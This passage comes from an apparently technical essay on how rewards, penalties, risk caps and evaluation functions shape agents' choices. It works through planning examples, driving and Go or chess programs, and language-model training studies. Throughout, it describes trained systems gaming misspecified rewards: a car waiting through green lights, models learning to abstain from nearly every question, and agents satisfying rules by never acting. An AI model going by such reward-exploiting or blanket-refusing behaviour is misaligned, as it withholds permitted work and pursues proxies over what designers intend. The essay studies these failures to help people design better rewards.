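The step-by-step version is easier to plan with. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the best action under it depends only on the current state, so the planner can work backwards as usual. Under whole-run CVaR, the best action can also depend on how the run has gone so far. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that there may be no best policy that ignores history or avoids randomness. Some planners therefore track a risk level along with the state. But according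 to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), the CVaR that such a method calculates for a policy can differ from the policy's true CVaR.

Repetition can also change which plan whole-run CVaR favours. Over 10,000 repetitions, good and bad luck largely even out. The worst 5% of runs then average about 38,000 with plan A, against 30,000 with plan B, so the agent takes A. In *Utility-Based Planning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) point out that an agent can go by the average if it repeats a gamble many times and cares only about the final total. They contrast this with an agent that gets each month's food from a lottery and can't store any surplus, so plenty in one month doesn't make up for hunger in another. Deaths raise the same problem, since a successful trip for one passenger doesn't compensate another who is killed.

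### Costs already incurred

A designer can also make an agent cautious while still having it maximize expected utility, by using a utility function that weighs large losses more than in proportion to their size. Many people's choices fit such a function. For example, Koenig (1997) notes in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that people buy insurance even though the premium is usually much larger than the average loss.

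A planner that adds up costs along the way gets wrong answers if it converts each cost to a utility separately, because the utility of a total isn't generally the sum of the utilities of its parts. Koenig and Simmons show that the best action can depend on costs already incurred.

Their example uses an agent whose utility is minus the square root of its total cost. It chooses between a sure cost of 0.48 and a gamble that costs 0.10 or 1.00 with even odds. If its cost so far is 0.10, the sure option has a utility of −0.76 and the gamble has an expected utility of −0.75, so it gambles. If its cost so far is 1.00, the figures are −1.22 and −1.23, so it takes the sure cost. This agent is risk-seeking, but less so as its costs rise. Its choice depends on the cost so far, so a planner has to treat the same situation reached at different costs as separate states, which can make the search far larger.

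Exponential utility functions are an exception. They give a total x the utility −e^(−kx), where a larger k means more aversion to risk. An earlier gain or loss of w multiplies every option's utility by the same positive number, e^(−kw), so it can't change their order. With k at 0.001, plan A is as good as a guaranteed 3.4, and the agent chooses it. With k at 0.002, plan A is only as good as a guaranteed 1.2, and the agent chooses plan B.

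Koenig and Simmons use this property to convert risk-sensitive planning problems into ones that ordinary planners can solve. But the agent's attitude to risk stays fixed, so it can't become more careful after losing most of what it had.

### What a reward on single steps can't express

Reinforcement learning usually attaches a reward to each state and action, regardless of what came before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward of this kind can express some tasks. In one example with two states and two actions, the agent should take a different action in each state. A robot would have a similar task if it visited two rooms in turn and had to leave the light on in exactly one.

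Suppose on-off and off-on both earn the highest possible total. Together they use four rewards, one each for on and off in each room. On-on and off-off together use the same four, so the two pairs have the same combined total. Neither on-on nor off-off can exceed the highest total, so both must equal it. Any set of rewards that makes both acceptable patterns best therefore makes leaving both lights on, or both off, equally good.

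Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. They also give a fast algorithm that, for a known environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

Adding the state of the first light to what the robot observes solves the problem. So does scoring the whole run, giving 1 if exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise. The limitation therefore applies to training rewards and to planners that add up rewards step by step, but not to a search-based agent that applies its payoff to the complete outcome.

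Averaging scores for whole runs also can't express some objectives. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective and prove that no averaged score can express the aim of producing a particular run with at least 50% probability, with no preference for higher probabilities. This is because a score that makes 50% better than 40% also makes 60% better than 50%. A cap on risk has the same form. Under a 2% cap, for example, a 2% risk is better than 3% but no worse than 1%.

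For some strict-priority rankings, no function that gives each policy a single number can reproduce the order. Each level of risk would need its own interval on the number line to hold the different payoffs possible at that level. There are uncountably many levels, but the line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it can't give one objective strict priority over another or require an objective to meet a threshold. Some reward will make any given deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state, but that reward can't also rank all the other policies correctly. Skalse and Abate think the full ranking matters more, because in complex tasks an algorithm often can't find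 the best policy and ends up with another.

They also prove that the standard risk-averse utility functions can't be written as step-by-step rewards, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state and the agent collects no more reward after reaching a leaf. A search-based agent that receives a single payoff for the complete outcome can also use any risk-averse utility, if the designer applies it directly to that payoff.

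### The dispute over a single expected utility

One response to these results is to question the tasks. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues prove that a reward on single steps, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express any preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and one further condition about time. The two-room task fails the time condition because whether the second light should be on depends on the first.

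Caps fail more basic conditions. Under a 0.5% cap, an agent choosing only between plans A and B takes B. Now suppose it must commit to a plan before a coin toss. On heads it carries out the plan, and on tails it stays at home for a payoff of 0. Plan A's risk falls to 0.5%, which the cap allows, and its average payoff is 4.95, against 1.5 for plan B, so the agent commits to A. The coin halves the chance of carrying out either plan, yet it reverses the choice. If the coin lands heads and the agent searches again under the same cap, it will switch back to B. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal, which can't happen to an agent that maximises expected utility.

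These arguments show that a single expected utility gives consistent choices, but those choices can still be bad if the payoffs are wrong. An agent that assigns the disaster a payoff of −500 will take plan A every time, even if the people affected would assign it −5,000. A 0.5% cap would rule out plan A without anyone having to agree on the disaster's payoff. People outside the project can also set a cap and check whether the agent meets it without knowing its payoffs. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that break the conditions are unreasonable or whether the conditions are too strict.

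Designers can get much of the caution they want from a search-based agent that maximizes expected utility by using larger penalties or a risk-averse utility on final outcomes. A cap on risk is most worth adding when people disagree about the size of the penalty or a regulator has set an acceptable level of risk. The cap then limits the damage if the penalty is too low, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to reduce risk further once it is under the cap.

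## Step costs, early endings and penalties that cause inaction

Penalties, caps and measures of risk apply to what happens during a run. But a run can end early, through a crash, a finished task or a time limit, and an agent that adds up rewards then counts the steps it never takes as zero. Ending early therefore raises its total if the remaining rewards would have added up to a negative number, and lowers it if they would have added up to a positive one.

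Adding the same constant to the utility of every complete outcome doesn't change an agent's choices, but adding a constant to the reward for every step can, because longer runs accumulate more of it. A designer who slightly penalizes each step to make the agent hurry therefore also gives it a reason to end the run by any means available.

### A corridor with a pit

Take a corridor with a goal worth +1 ten steps to the agent's right and a pit worth −1 one step to its left. Either one ends the run, and each step costs c. Reaching the goal scores 1 − 10c and falling into the pit scores −1 − c, so the pit is the better choice when

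−1 − c > 1 − 10c, or c > 2/9 ≈ 0.22.

With a step cost of 0.25, reaching the goal scores −1.5 and entering the pit scores −1.25. An agent with a perfect model of the corridor will therefore walk into the pit, and searching further ahead won't change its choice.

The threshold is the gap between the two payoffs divided by the number of extra steps. If the goal is 100 steps away, the threshold falls to 2/99, or about 0.02. A step cost that works in a small test can therefore be too high in a larger environment with the same goal and pit payoffs.

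One fix is to keep charging the agent for each step after a bad ending. Suppose runs have a limit of 20 steps and the charge stops at the goal but not in the pit. The pit then scores −1 − 20c, which is worse than 1 − 10c for any positive c, and the agent still has a reason to reach the goal quickly. If the task has no time limit and rewards are discounted by γ per step, the charges after the ending add up to c/(1 − γ). With c at 0.25 and γ at 0.99, the designer would need to lower the pit's payoff by about 25 to include these charges.

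### The 4×3 grid

A standard textbook example adds chance to the agent's moves. In the version in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a robot moves through a grid of three rows and four columns, with a wall on one square and exits worth +1 and −1 on two others. Each move goes the intended way 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. The robot also receives a fixed reward for each ordinary square it enters, and Gao gives the best policy for several values of that reward.

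| Reward per ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1, accepting some risk of slipping into the −1 |
| −0.04 | Take a longer, safer route, with a little risk left |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of entering the −1 exit |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

These cases don't cover every value, but they show how much the step reward matters. The rewards at the two exits differ by 2 in every row, yet the robot's behavior ranges from taking no risk of reaching the bad exit to walking straight into it.

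When the step reward is just below 0, the robot in the square beside the −1 exit avoids that exit by pushing against the wall on the opposite side. It stays put 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one of two safe squares, so getting away takes five attempts on average. If the penalty per step is no more than 0.0221, those five attempts lower its total reward by at most about 0.11. With larger penalties, the robot does better by accepting a small risk of entering the −1 exit.

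Published values for this grid can differ because authors count step costs differently. With a step cost of 0.04, Gao gives the starting square a value of 0.705, while Hahsler, in *MDP*, calculates 0.745. The whole difference arises because Gao also subtracts the step cost for the square where the robot starts. Gao's values are 0.04 lower on every ordinary square, so the best moves are the same.

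Hahsler's code returns a reward of 0 once the robot is in an exit, and it stops each simulated run after 100 moves. One randomly chosen policy used all 100 moves in each of 1,000 runs and scored −4 every time. With a limit of 1,000 moves, it would have scored −40. Going straight to the −1 exit would have given the robot a better total, about −1.12.

The last row of the table has a counterpart in driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) examined the reward used to train Roach, an earlier driving system. The car gets reward at every step for matching a target speed, which is 0 at a red light, so it gets reward for standing still. In some training runs, the car learned to wait through green lights for the next red one. In many of them it eventually stopped doing this, but after training it still slowed down as it approached green lights.

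### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this reversal for an idealised agent. The agent knows exactly how its environment responds to each action and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Death means that it receives no further observations or rewards and takes no further actions. If the probabilities of its possible next observations add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues show that the agent values death exactly as it would a permanent state with a reward of 0.

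When no reward is negative, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value other than 0. Certain death is worth 0, and the best alternative is worth more. When every reward is negative, every alternative is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 makes them range from −1 to 0, which can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

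The second result holds only if every reward is strictly below 0. A future of perfect rewards, shifted from 1 to 0, would have the same value as death. The reversal also depends on death staying at 0 while the other rewards shift. If the designer represents death as an explicit state and subtracts 1 from its reward too, the agent's preferences don't change.

The theorem covers only actions that are certain to kill the agent, but similar arithmetic applies when death is only a risk. If surviving leads to a future worth V and an action kills the agent with probability p, the action is worth (1 − p)V. When V is negative, a higher risk of death makes the action more attractive.

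An agent that has to learn about its environment also faces the problem that it never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues show that one idealised learner grows more confident that its environment is safe the longer it survives. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows approaches 0, whatever the true risk. Ordinary training in a simulator avoids this by restarting the agent after each crash so it can learn from what happened.

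### Ending the run as a penalty

Some designers end the run on purpose as a punishment. In CaRL, the driving system that Jaeger and colleagues built, the training reward at each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T.

RC is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a full route is worth 100 points. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run, and T is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and red-light violations.

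A collision therefore forfeits the remaining reward and subtracts 1 point, whatever the car hits. The remaining reward shrinks as the car nears its destination. Discounting also reduces it, because the system makes ten decisions a second and uses a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows the total loss from a collision on a 1 km training route if the car would otherwise have finished without faults at 16.4 km/h, its average speed in testing.

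| Route left | Points lost, without discounting | Points lost, with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 101 | 5.6 |
| 100 m | 11 | 5.1 |
| 10 m | 2 | 1.9 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

Gao points out that a discount factor can stand for a chance that the run ends before the next step. At ten steps a second, 0.99 amounts to a 1% chance every tenth of a second, so the reward makes waiting expensive. Suppose the car can wait for n steps or go at once with a probability p of crashing. If the rest of the route is worth V, the two choices are equally good when

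(1 − p)V − p = 0.99ⁿV.

With most of the route left, V is about 4.6. Avoiding a one-second wait then justifies a collision risk of up to about 8%, and avoiding a ten-second wait justifies up to about 52%.

A near miss can further reduce what the car loses in a later collision. If the car comes too close to hitting something, CaRL halves its reward for the next 500 simulator steps, or 50 seconds. During that time the car has about half as much to lose, so a crash early in the route loses it about 3.3 points instead of 5.6.

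The trained car was much safer than one would expect from these figures. On the CARLA simulator's test routes, its collision rates were 0.01 for pedestrians and 0.36 for vehicles, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach. Perhaps avoiding a crash usually takes little time, so that even a small penalty can be enough. A rule-based planner called PDM-Lite did better, at 0.00 and 0.18, but it drove more slowly and had advance information about the test scenarios.

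The effect of having nothing left to lose did appear in a second simulator, nuPlan, where every run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Jaeger and colleagues found that the trained cars drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less weight on avoiding collisions. They changed the reward so that 60 of the 100 points came from surviving, at 0.4 points per step. A car that crashes halfway through the run then loses at least 30 points before discounting, even if it has already finished its route. The step reward gives the car no reason to dawdle, because finishing the route doesn't end the run.

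Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that the car doesn't learn early in training to avoid driving. Staying parked scores 0, while a beginner that crashes after covering 2% of the route scores 1 before discounting. The drawback is that a car that crashes halfway through every trip still scores 49 per trip, more than it would by staying parked. Before discounting, staying parked scores higher only if the car would crash within the first 1% of the route, which is 10 m on a 1 km route.

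### Penalties too high for a beginner

A large penalty has the opposite problem. In the 10 km driving example, a crash penalty of 100,000 made the car stay parked unless it could go about a million kilometres between crashes. That threshold may be right for a finished product, but a car at the start of training crashes far more often, so its best policy is to stay parked, and it gets no practice.

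A search-based agent with an accurate model can find a safe route without practice by comparing routes in simulation. It can drive as soon as one is safe enough. If every route is too dangerous, staying parked is the correct response to the payoff.

Penalties don't have to be large to cause inaction. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier driving reward that contained only penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Under that reward, standing still is the best policy in traffic that reacts to the car. The system still learned to drive because its designers also trained it to imitate human drivers, and because the other cars in its simulator replayed recorded journeys and would hit it if it stayed still.

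### Answering or abstaining

A similar choice arises when designers train language models not to guess. A common scoring rule gives +1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L/(1 + L).

When L is 4.5, the threshold is about 0.82. A designer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure would set L to 9.

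An agent that knows p for each question can apply this rule directly, but training with the same scores can produce a model that answers almost nothing. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model has a 90% chance of getting an easy one right and a 20% chance on a hard one. With L at 4.5, answering an easy question scores 0.45 on average and answering a hard one scores −3.4. The average score per question is about −1.48 if the model answers everything, 0 if it answers nothing, and about 0.23 if it answers only the easy half.

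A model that starts by answering nearly everything gets a strong push to answer less. The same parameters affect its decision on every question, so the losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. As it answers less often, it gets less feedback that could correct this. In Che and colleagues' equations, the push from the reward is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000.

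Designers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This doesn't prevent the collapse, because the penalty's pull back towards that model contains the same factor and fades as well. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

Che and colleagues simulated this with L at 4.5. When the model had a strong signal of which questions were easy, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions and averaged 0.199 points, but the trained policy answered none.

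They also trained real language models on a mixture of trivia questions where answering everything would lose points. They tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 separate questions that it usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

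A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered about 6,000 steps later. Both models came from the same family, and the researchers chose the mixture of questions to meet the conditions for collapse. The experiments therefore show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how common it is.

Some training methods also remove the effect of the penalty's size. For several attempts at the same question, they subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of eight answers and the other seven abstain, the attempt that answers scores √7, or about 2.6, if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether L is 1, 4.5 or 9. When answers are rare, the model is therefore trained as if L were 1. It learns to answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%, although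 the designer set a threshold of 82%.

Che and colleagues' repair is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence c. The score is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model is in use, the system withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below L/(1 + L). The designer can then change L without retraining, much as a search-based agent uses a corrected payoff in its next search.

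The 2Y term is needed because the confidence score alone can reward wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79 on the confidence score. If it deliberately gave wrong answers and reported 0% confidence, it would score 1. Adding the 2Y term raises the first average to 1.39 and leaves the second at 1, so the model scores higher by trying to answer correctly.

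In the simulation with the strong signal, this method answered 44.2% of questions and averaged 0.194 points, close to the best possible. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. By the end, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions and its accuracy was 94%. The researchers read confidence from the models' internal activity, so it is unclear whether the method would work with confidence that a model states in words.

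### Penalising actions along the way

Penalties can also cause inaction in agents that carry out longer tasks. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs, penalizing each step that produced an error and giving no reward for success. In all three runs, the model's success rate collapsed to essentially zero, since the easiest way to avoid errors was not to attempt the proof. When they added a reward for making progress, two of three runs still collapsed and the third reached a perfect success rate.

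Rewarding success doesn't always remove the danger. If every attempt at a task fails, the reward for success is the same each time and gives the model nothing to learn from. The penalty may still differ between attempts, so it becomes the only signal, and it favours doing less. Li and Shi recommend four precautions:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and don't penalise a lack of progress.
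- Keep the reward for completing the task as the main reason to act.
- Give credit for the correct alternative to each forbidden action.
- Make sure the agent tries that alternative early in training, with a few demonstrations if necessary, and that it can't easily game the check.

They tested penalties for destructive commands on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent controls a computer through typed commands. Over five runs, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per task with the penalty and 3.71 when rewarded only for success. It also took about 13 productive actions per task with the penalty, compared with 4 without it. Its success rate was low either way, at 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without. The test therefore shows that a penalty can reduce harm without causing inaction, but not how it would affect a more capable agent's success rate.

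In a simulated airline's customer service, an agent trained with general rules, such as confirming before acting, learned inaction within a few rounds of training because it could obey the rules by never taking the risky actions. Rules based on the airline's own policies avoided this, but on average did no better than rewarding success alone.

### A penalty smaller than one skill point

A penalty that doesn't cause inaction can still be out of proportion to the harm. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained therapy chatbots in ten-turn conversations with simulated patients. An automatic judge scored nine therapy skills from 0 to 6. Each score was divided by 6 and added to the reward, so each skill could contribute at most 1. The judge also checked for four safety failures: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or difficulty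 with daily functioning. Each failure carried a penalty of 0.1.

Improving one skill by a point adds about 0.17 to the reward, so a chatbot that ignored a patient in crisis but set a slightly better agenda could score higher than one that dealt with the crisis. A penalty above 1 would outweigh the full range of any one skill, and a penalty above 9 would outweigh all nine together. Using the same penalty for every failure also treats unlicensed medication advice as equal to ignoring an imminent risk of suicide.

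Three of the four failures are omissions, so this chatbot can't avoid them by saying less. Instead of making it passive, a larger penalty might lead it to bring up crises or abuse in conversations where they aren't relevant, especially if the judge gives false alarms.

After training, human raters gave a 4-billion-parameter model an average skill score of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.15, and its rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Safety improved even though the penalty was small, but the training also rewarded skill, so this before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

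## Scoring situations before the outcome is known

A reward or penalty applies to something that has happened in a run. A search that stops partway must also score what hasn't happened yet, using an evaluation function that should estimate the eventual payoff. A designer who has decided how bad each outcome is can still lose that information by estimating the wrong quantity. Most of the evidence comes from Go and chess programs, because their designers have tried several quantities over many thousands of games.

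### From weighted features to learned predictions

Shannon chose the weights in his chess formula by hand. Most strong programs now learn their scoring functions from games. In programs modelled on AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for Go, chess and shogi, a neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The network trains on games the program plays against itself, in which every position is labelled with the game's final result.

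*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, a program of this kind. Its network is trained with a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the result that occurred. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies, so a position that leads to a win 70% of the time should score about 0.7.

A game's result is a noisy label for its hundreds of positions, so Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. If a player lost by misjudging one corner, the ownership prediction directs the correction to that corner, which the result alone can't do. When Wu removed these extra predictions, training to the same strength took about 1.65 times as long.

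A learned estimate also depends on who is playing. Self-play measures the chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. According to the documentation of the chess program Stockfish, a player can still win from a position with a negative score if the opponent is weak.

### Slack moves

AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, estimated the probability of winning. That measure ignores the margin, so a loss by half a point is as bad as a rout. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, recall that AlphaGo became famous for "slack" moves, which gave away points when it was ahead. Observers first took these for mistakes, but later realised that once the win was secure, the network did not rank efficient moves above others. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, this behaviour began at a win probability of roughly 98%.

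A formula from Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *SAI*, shows why. They model the chance of winning with x extra points as

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(L + x))),

where L is the player's expected lead and β is larger when the lead is more certain. With β at 1, a player 8 points ahead has a 99.97% chance of winning. A careless move that gives away 3 points leaves 99.33%, and a small error in the network's estimate can hide the difference. The same happens in lost games. A player 8 points behind has a 0.03% chance, and one 11 points behind has 0.002%. Morandin and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradient, a problem in training neural networks where the signal for improvement becomes too small to use.

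If a planner is scored only on whether it wins, it receives no penalty for weak moves that don't change the result. If its failures differ in severity, the same scoring would treat them all alike, as a single penalty for every crash does.

Win probability can also mislead people who study the games. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that a one-point mistake might shift it by 5% early in a game and by 50% near the end. In a game with a large handicap, the favoured player may lose points steadily while the win probability stays above 90%, until one more small error makes it collapse.

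### Average margin

Scoring positions by the average final margin removes the slackness but can make an agent gamble. Suppose one move wins by 40 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. Another move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. Their average margins are +5 and +0.4, so an agent that maximises margin chooses the first move, which loses 70% of the time.

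Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, tested this target on a small 9×9 board. They trained Leela Zero, an open-source Go program based on AlphaGo's successor, to predict the score difference instead of the winner. After 1.4 million games of self-play, the program had stopped improving. It won 48% of its games against a version of Morandin's program SAI rated at about 3,000, and 15.5% against one rated at about 3,500. SAI's training went on to produce even stronger versions.

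It also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, although it was clearly ahead several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly overreached, trying to enlarge its margin when a narrow win was available, as expected from the arithmetic. The amateur co-wrote the paper, and the comparison with SAI involved other differences in training, so the target may not explain the whole gap.

The average margin is also hard to interpret when a program is losing. In a forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu describes a position where KataGo loses by 20 points on average. Steady play would keep the loss to about 4 points but could not win, so the program chooses a complicated line with a slim chance of winning and a much larger average loss. The 20 therefore greatly overstates how far behind the program is. Wu changed the figure shown to users but kept the average in the program's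 own calculations.

### KataGo's blend

KataGo's search maximises a mixture of winning and margin. For a final margin of x points, the utility is

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board (19 in a full-sized game) and x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins. Wu set c at 0.5 for the first two days of training and at 0.4 afterwards. With x₀ at 0, the safe move in the example above scores about 0.81 and the gamble about −0.40, so KataGo would choose the safe move.

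The formula sets how much points count relative to winning. With c at 0.4, one certain point above the predicted margin is worth about 0.7 percentage points of win probability, ten are worth about 6, and forty about 14. Because the curve flattens, an unlikely huge gain or loss can't dominate the average. That suits Go, but in a task where a huge loss is a disaster, the flattening would understate how bad the loss is.

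Re-centring the curve at each search keeps extra points worthwhile when the program is far ahead. Without it, a point gained at a lead of 30 would add less than a third as much to the payoff as one gained in an even game. The drawback is that the payoff for a given result changes during play. A final lead of 10 adds 0.12 when KataGo predicts an even game but subtracts 0.21 when it predicts a win by 30.

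Wu added the margin term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's program, when both searched the same number of positions. Wu didn't report a version trained without the margin term, so it is unclear whether the term made KataGo stronger or weaker.

### SAI's imaginary handicaps

SAI scores moves by its probability of winning, but when it is ahead, it calculates that probability as if it had given the opponent some points. A setting of 1 means the handicap that would make the game even, and 0.5 means the handicap that would move the win probability halfway to 50%. SAI averages its probability of winning over all handicaps between two settings, called μ and λ.

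In the earlier example, plain win probability separated the careful move from the careless one by 0.6 percentage points. With λ at 0.5 and μ at 0, the careful move scores about 96% and the careless one about 71%. With both settings at 1, the scores become 50% and 5%, and the program tries to gain every point it can.

Morandin and colleagues measured the downside of this adjustment. The table gives averages for three strong networks playing White, with the adjustment active only when the estimated chance of winning was above 50%. White has an advantage under the rules they used, so the networks win more than half their games as White against themselves.

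| λ and μ | Wins against itself | Average winning margin | Wins against a much weaker network | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1 and 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

The mildest setting added 10 points to the margin against the weaker opponent without measurably reducing the win rate, but it lowered the win rate by 5 percentage points against an equal opponent.

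When SAI is behind, the adjustment makes it overestimate its chances. Morandin and colleagues hoped that this would keep its play solid until a weaker opponent made a mistake. In one very unfavourable handicap, setting λ to 0.5 raised the win rates of two networks from under 5% to 12% and 22.5%, but made no noticeable difference to the third. In less extreme handicaps, the effect was inconsistent.

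Two strong amateurs also reviewed 40 won games without knowing which program had played them. They found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's 20 games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's 20. Yet Leela Zero beat that version of SAI in 359 of 400 direct games. Leela Zero looked worse in the review because the reviewers cared about points, which its payoff did not count.

*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) trains an AlphaZero-style agent using only a ranking of outcomes, which can place big wins above small ones. The designer doesn't have to choose how to weigh winning against margin, but the method still implies a weighting, as the ranking rule for medical treatments does.

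### Pawns, wins and draws

Chess programs traditionally reported their evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero, and its developers' *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains that this scale isn't linear. A player one pawn down can usually avoid losing and a player two pawns down usually can't, but being 11 pawns down instead of 10 makes no difference.

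Stockfish still scores positions in centipawns, but a score of 100 now means a 50% chance of winning when Stockfish plays itself with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. A score of 0 means equal chances and an almost certain draw. The developers refit the scale as the program changes. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a page from a site that tests new versions of Stockfish, records one such update, based on about 2 million games. After the update, a position previously displayed as 78 centipawns was displayed as roughly 100.

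The update changed only the displayed numbers, not the program's moves. Stockfish uses minimax, which needs only the ranking of positions, but an agent that averages scores could not use centipawns safely. On the new curve, scores of 0, 50, 100 and 150 centipawns correspond to winning chances of about 1%, 8%, 50% and 92%. An even gamble between a position at 0 and one at 100 averages 50 centipawns, which suggests an 8% chance of winning, but the real chance is about 25%.

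Leela Chess Zero used probabilities internally from the start, but until July 2019 it had a single number that counted a draw as half a win. A position with a 40% chance of winning, 20% of drawing and 40% of losing scored 0.5, the same as a certain draw. Since that date its networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately. The developers compare two drawn games from a computer championship. In one, Leela's predicted chance of a draw stayed below 50% until move 50, although Stockfish had rated the position 0.0, or even, since move 22. In the other, Leela predicted a draw from early on.

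Separate predictions matter when the payoffs change. A player who must win the last game of a match should choose the sharp position for its 40% chance of a win, while a player who needs only a draw should choose the certain draw. With separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, a designer can apply either set of payoffs at decision time without retraining the network. The same design would suit other planners, which could predict the chance of each serious outcome and multiply it during search by whatever payoff people currently agree on.

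Chess programs can also take longer than necessary to win, since a late checkmate earns as much as an early one. A post in the forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* describes hypothetical payoffs of 1 point for a win in 100 moves, 1.1 for a win in 90 and 1.2 for a win in 80. If a loss scores 0, an agent with those payoffs would accept up to a 17% chance of losing to win in 80 moves instead of 100.

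A separate estimate of how many moves remain avoids that trade-off. Haque (2021) notes that Leela's developers added one, which a search can use to choose between equally certain wins. Stockfish reports a score of 200 pawns for reaching an endgame that a database lists as won, minus a hundredth of a pawn for each move by either player needed to get there.

### The horizon effect

An accurate scale doesn't help if the search stops at the wrong moment. Suppose a chess program looks six half-moves ahead and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop, worth 3 points, on the sixth. It can offer a pawn, worth 1, that the opponent must take. This uses up two half-moves and pushes the loss of the bishop to the eighth, outside the search. The line now appears to lose 1 point instead of 3, so the program gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop too.

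Any agent with limited lookahead can score an action that only postpones a disaster as highly as one that prevents it, unless its evaluation function gives lower scores to situations where the danger remains. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

Shannon proposed applying his formula only to quiet positions, with no captures pending. Stockfish searches some important moves, such as checks, beyond its nominal depth, but discards most others to save time. At a nominal depth of 50, it considers an average of about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. As a result, it sometimes misses short forced checkmates that a full search would find at a depth of about nine. This kind of search can therefore miss a nearby disaster if it begins with a move that looks unpromising.

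### When an estimate becomes a reward

A search counts an evaluation once, at the point where it stops, whereas an agent collects a reward every time it reaches the rewarded state. Designers who want to speed up training often reward signs of progress, and so treat an estimate of future payoff as part of the payoff itself.

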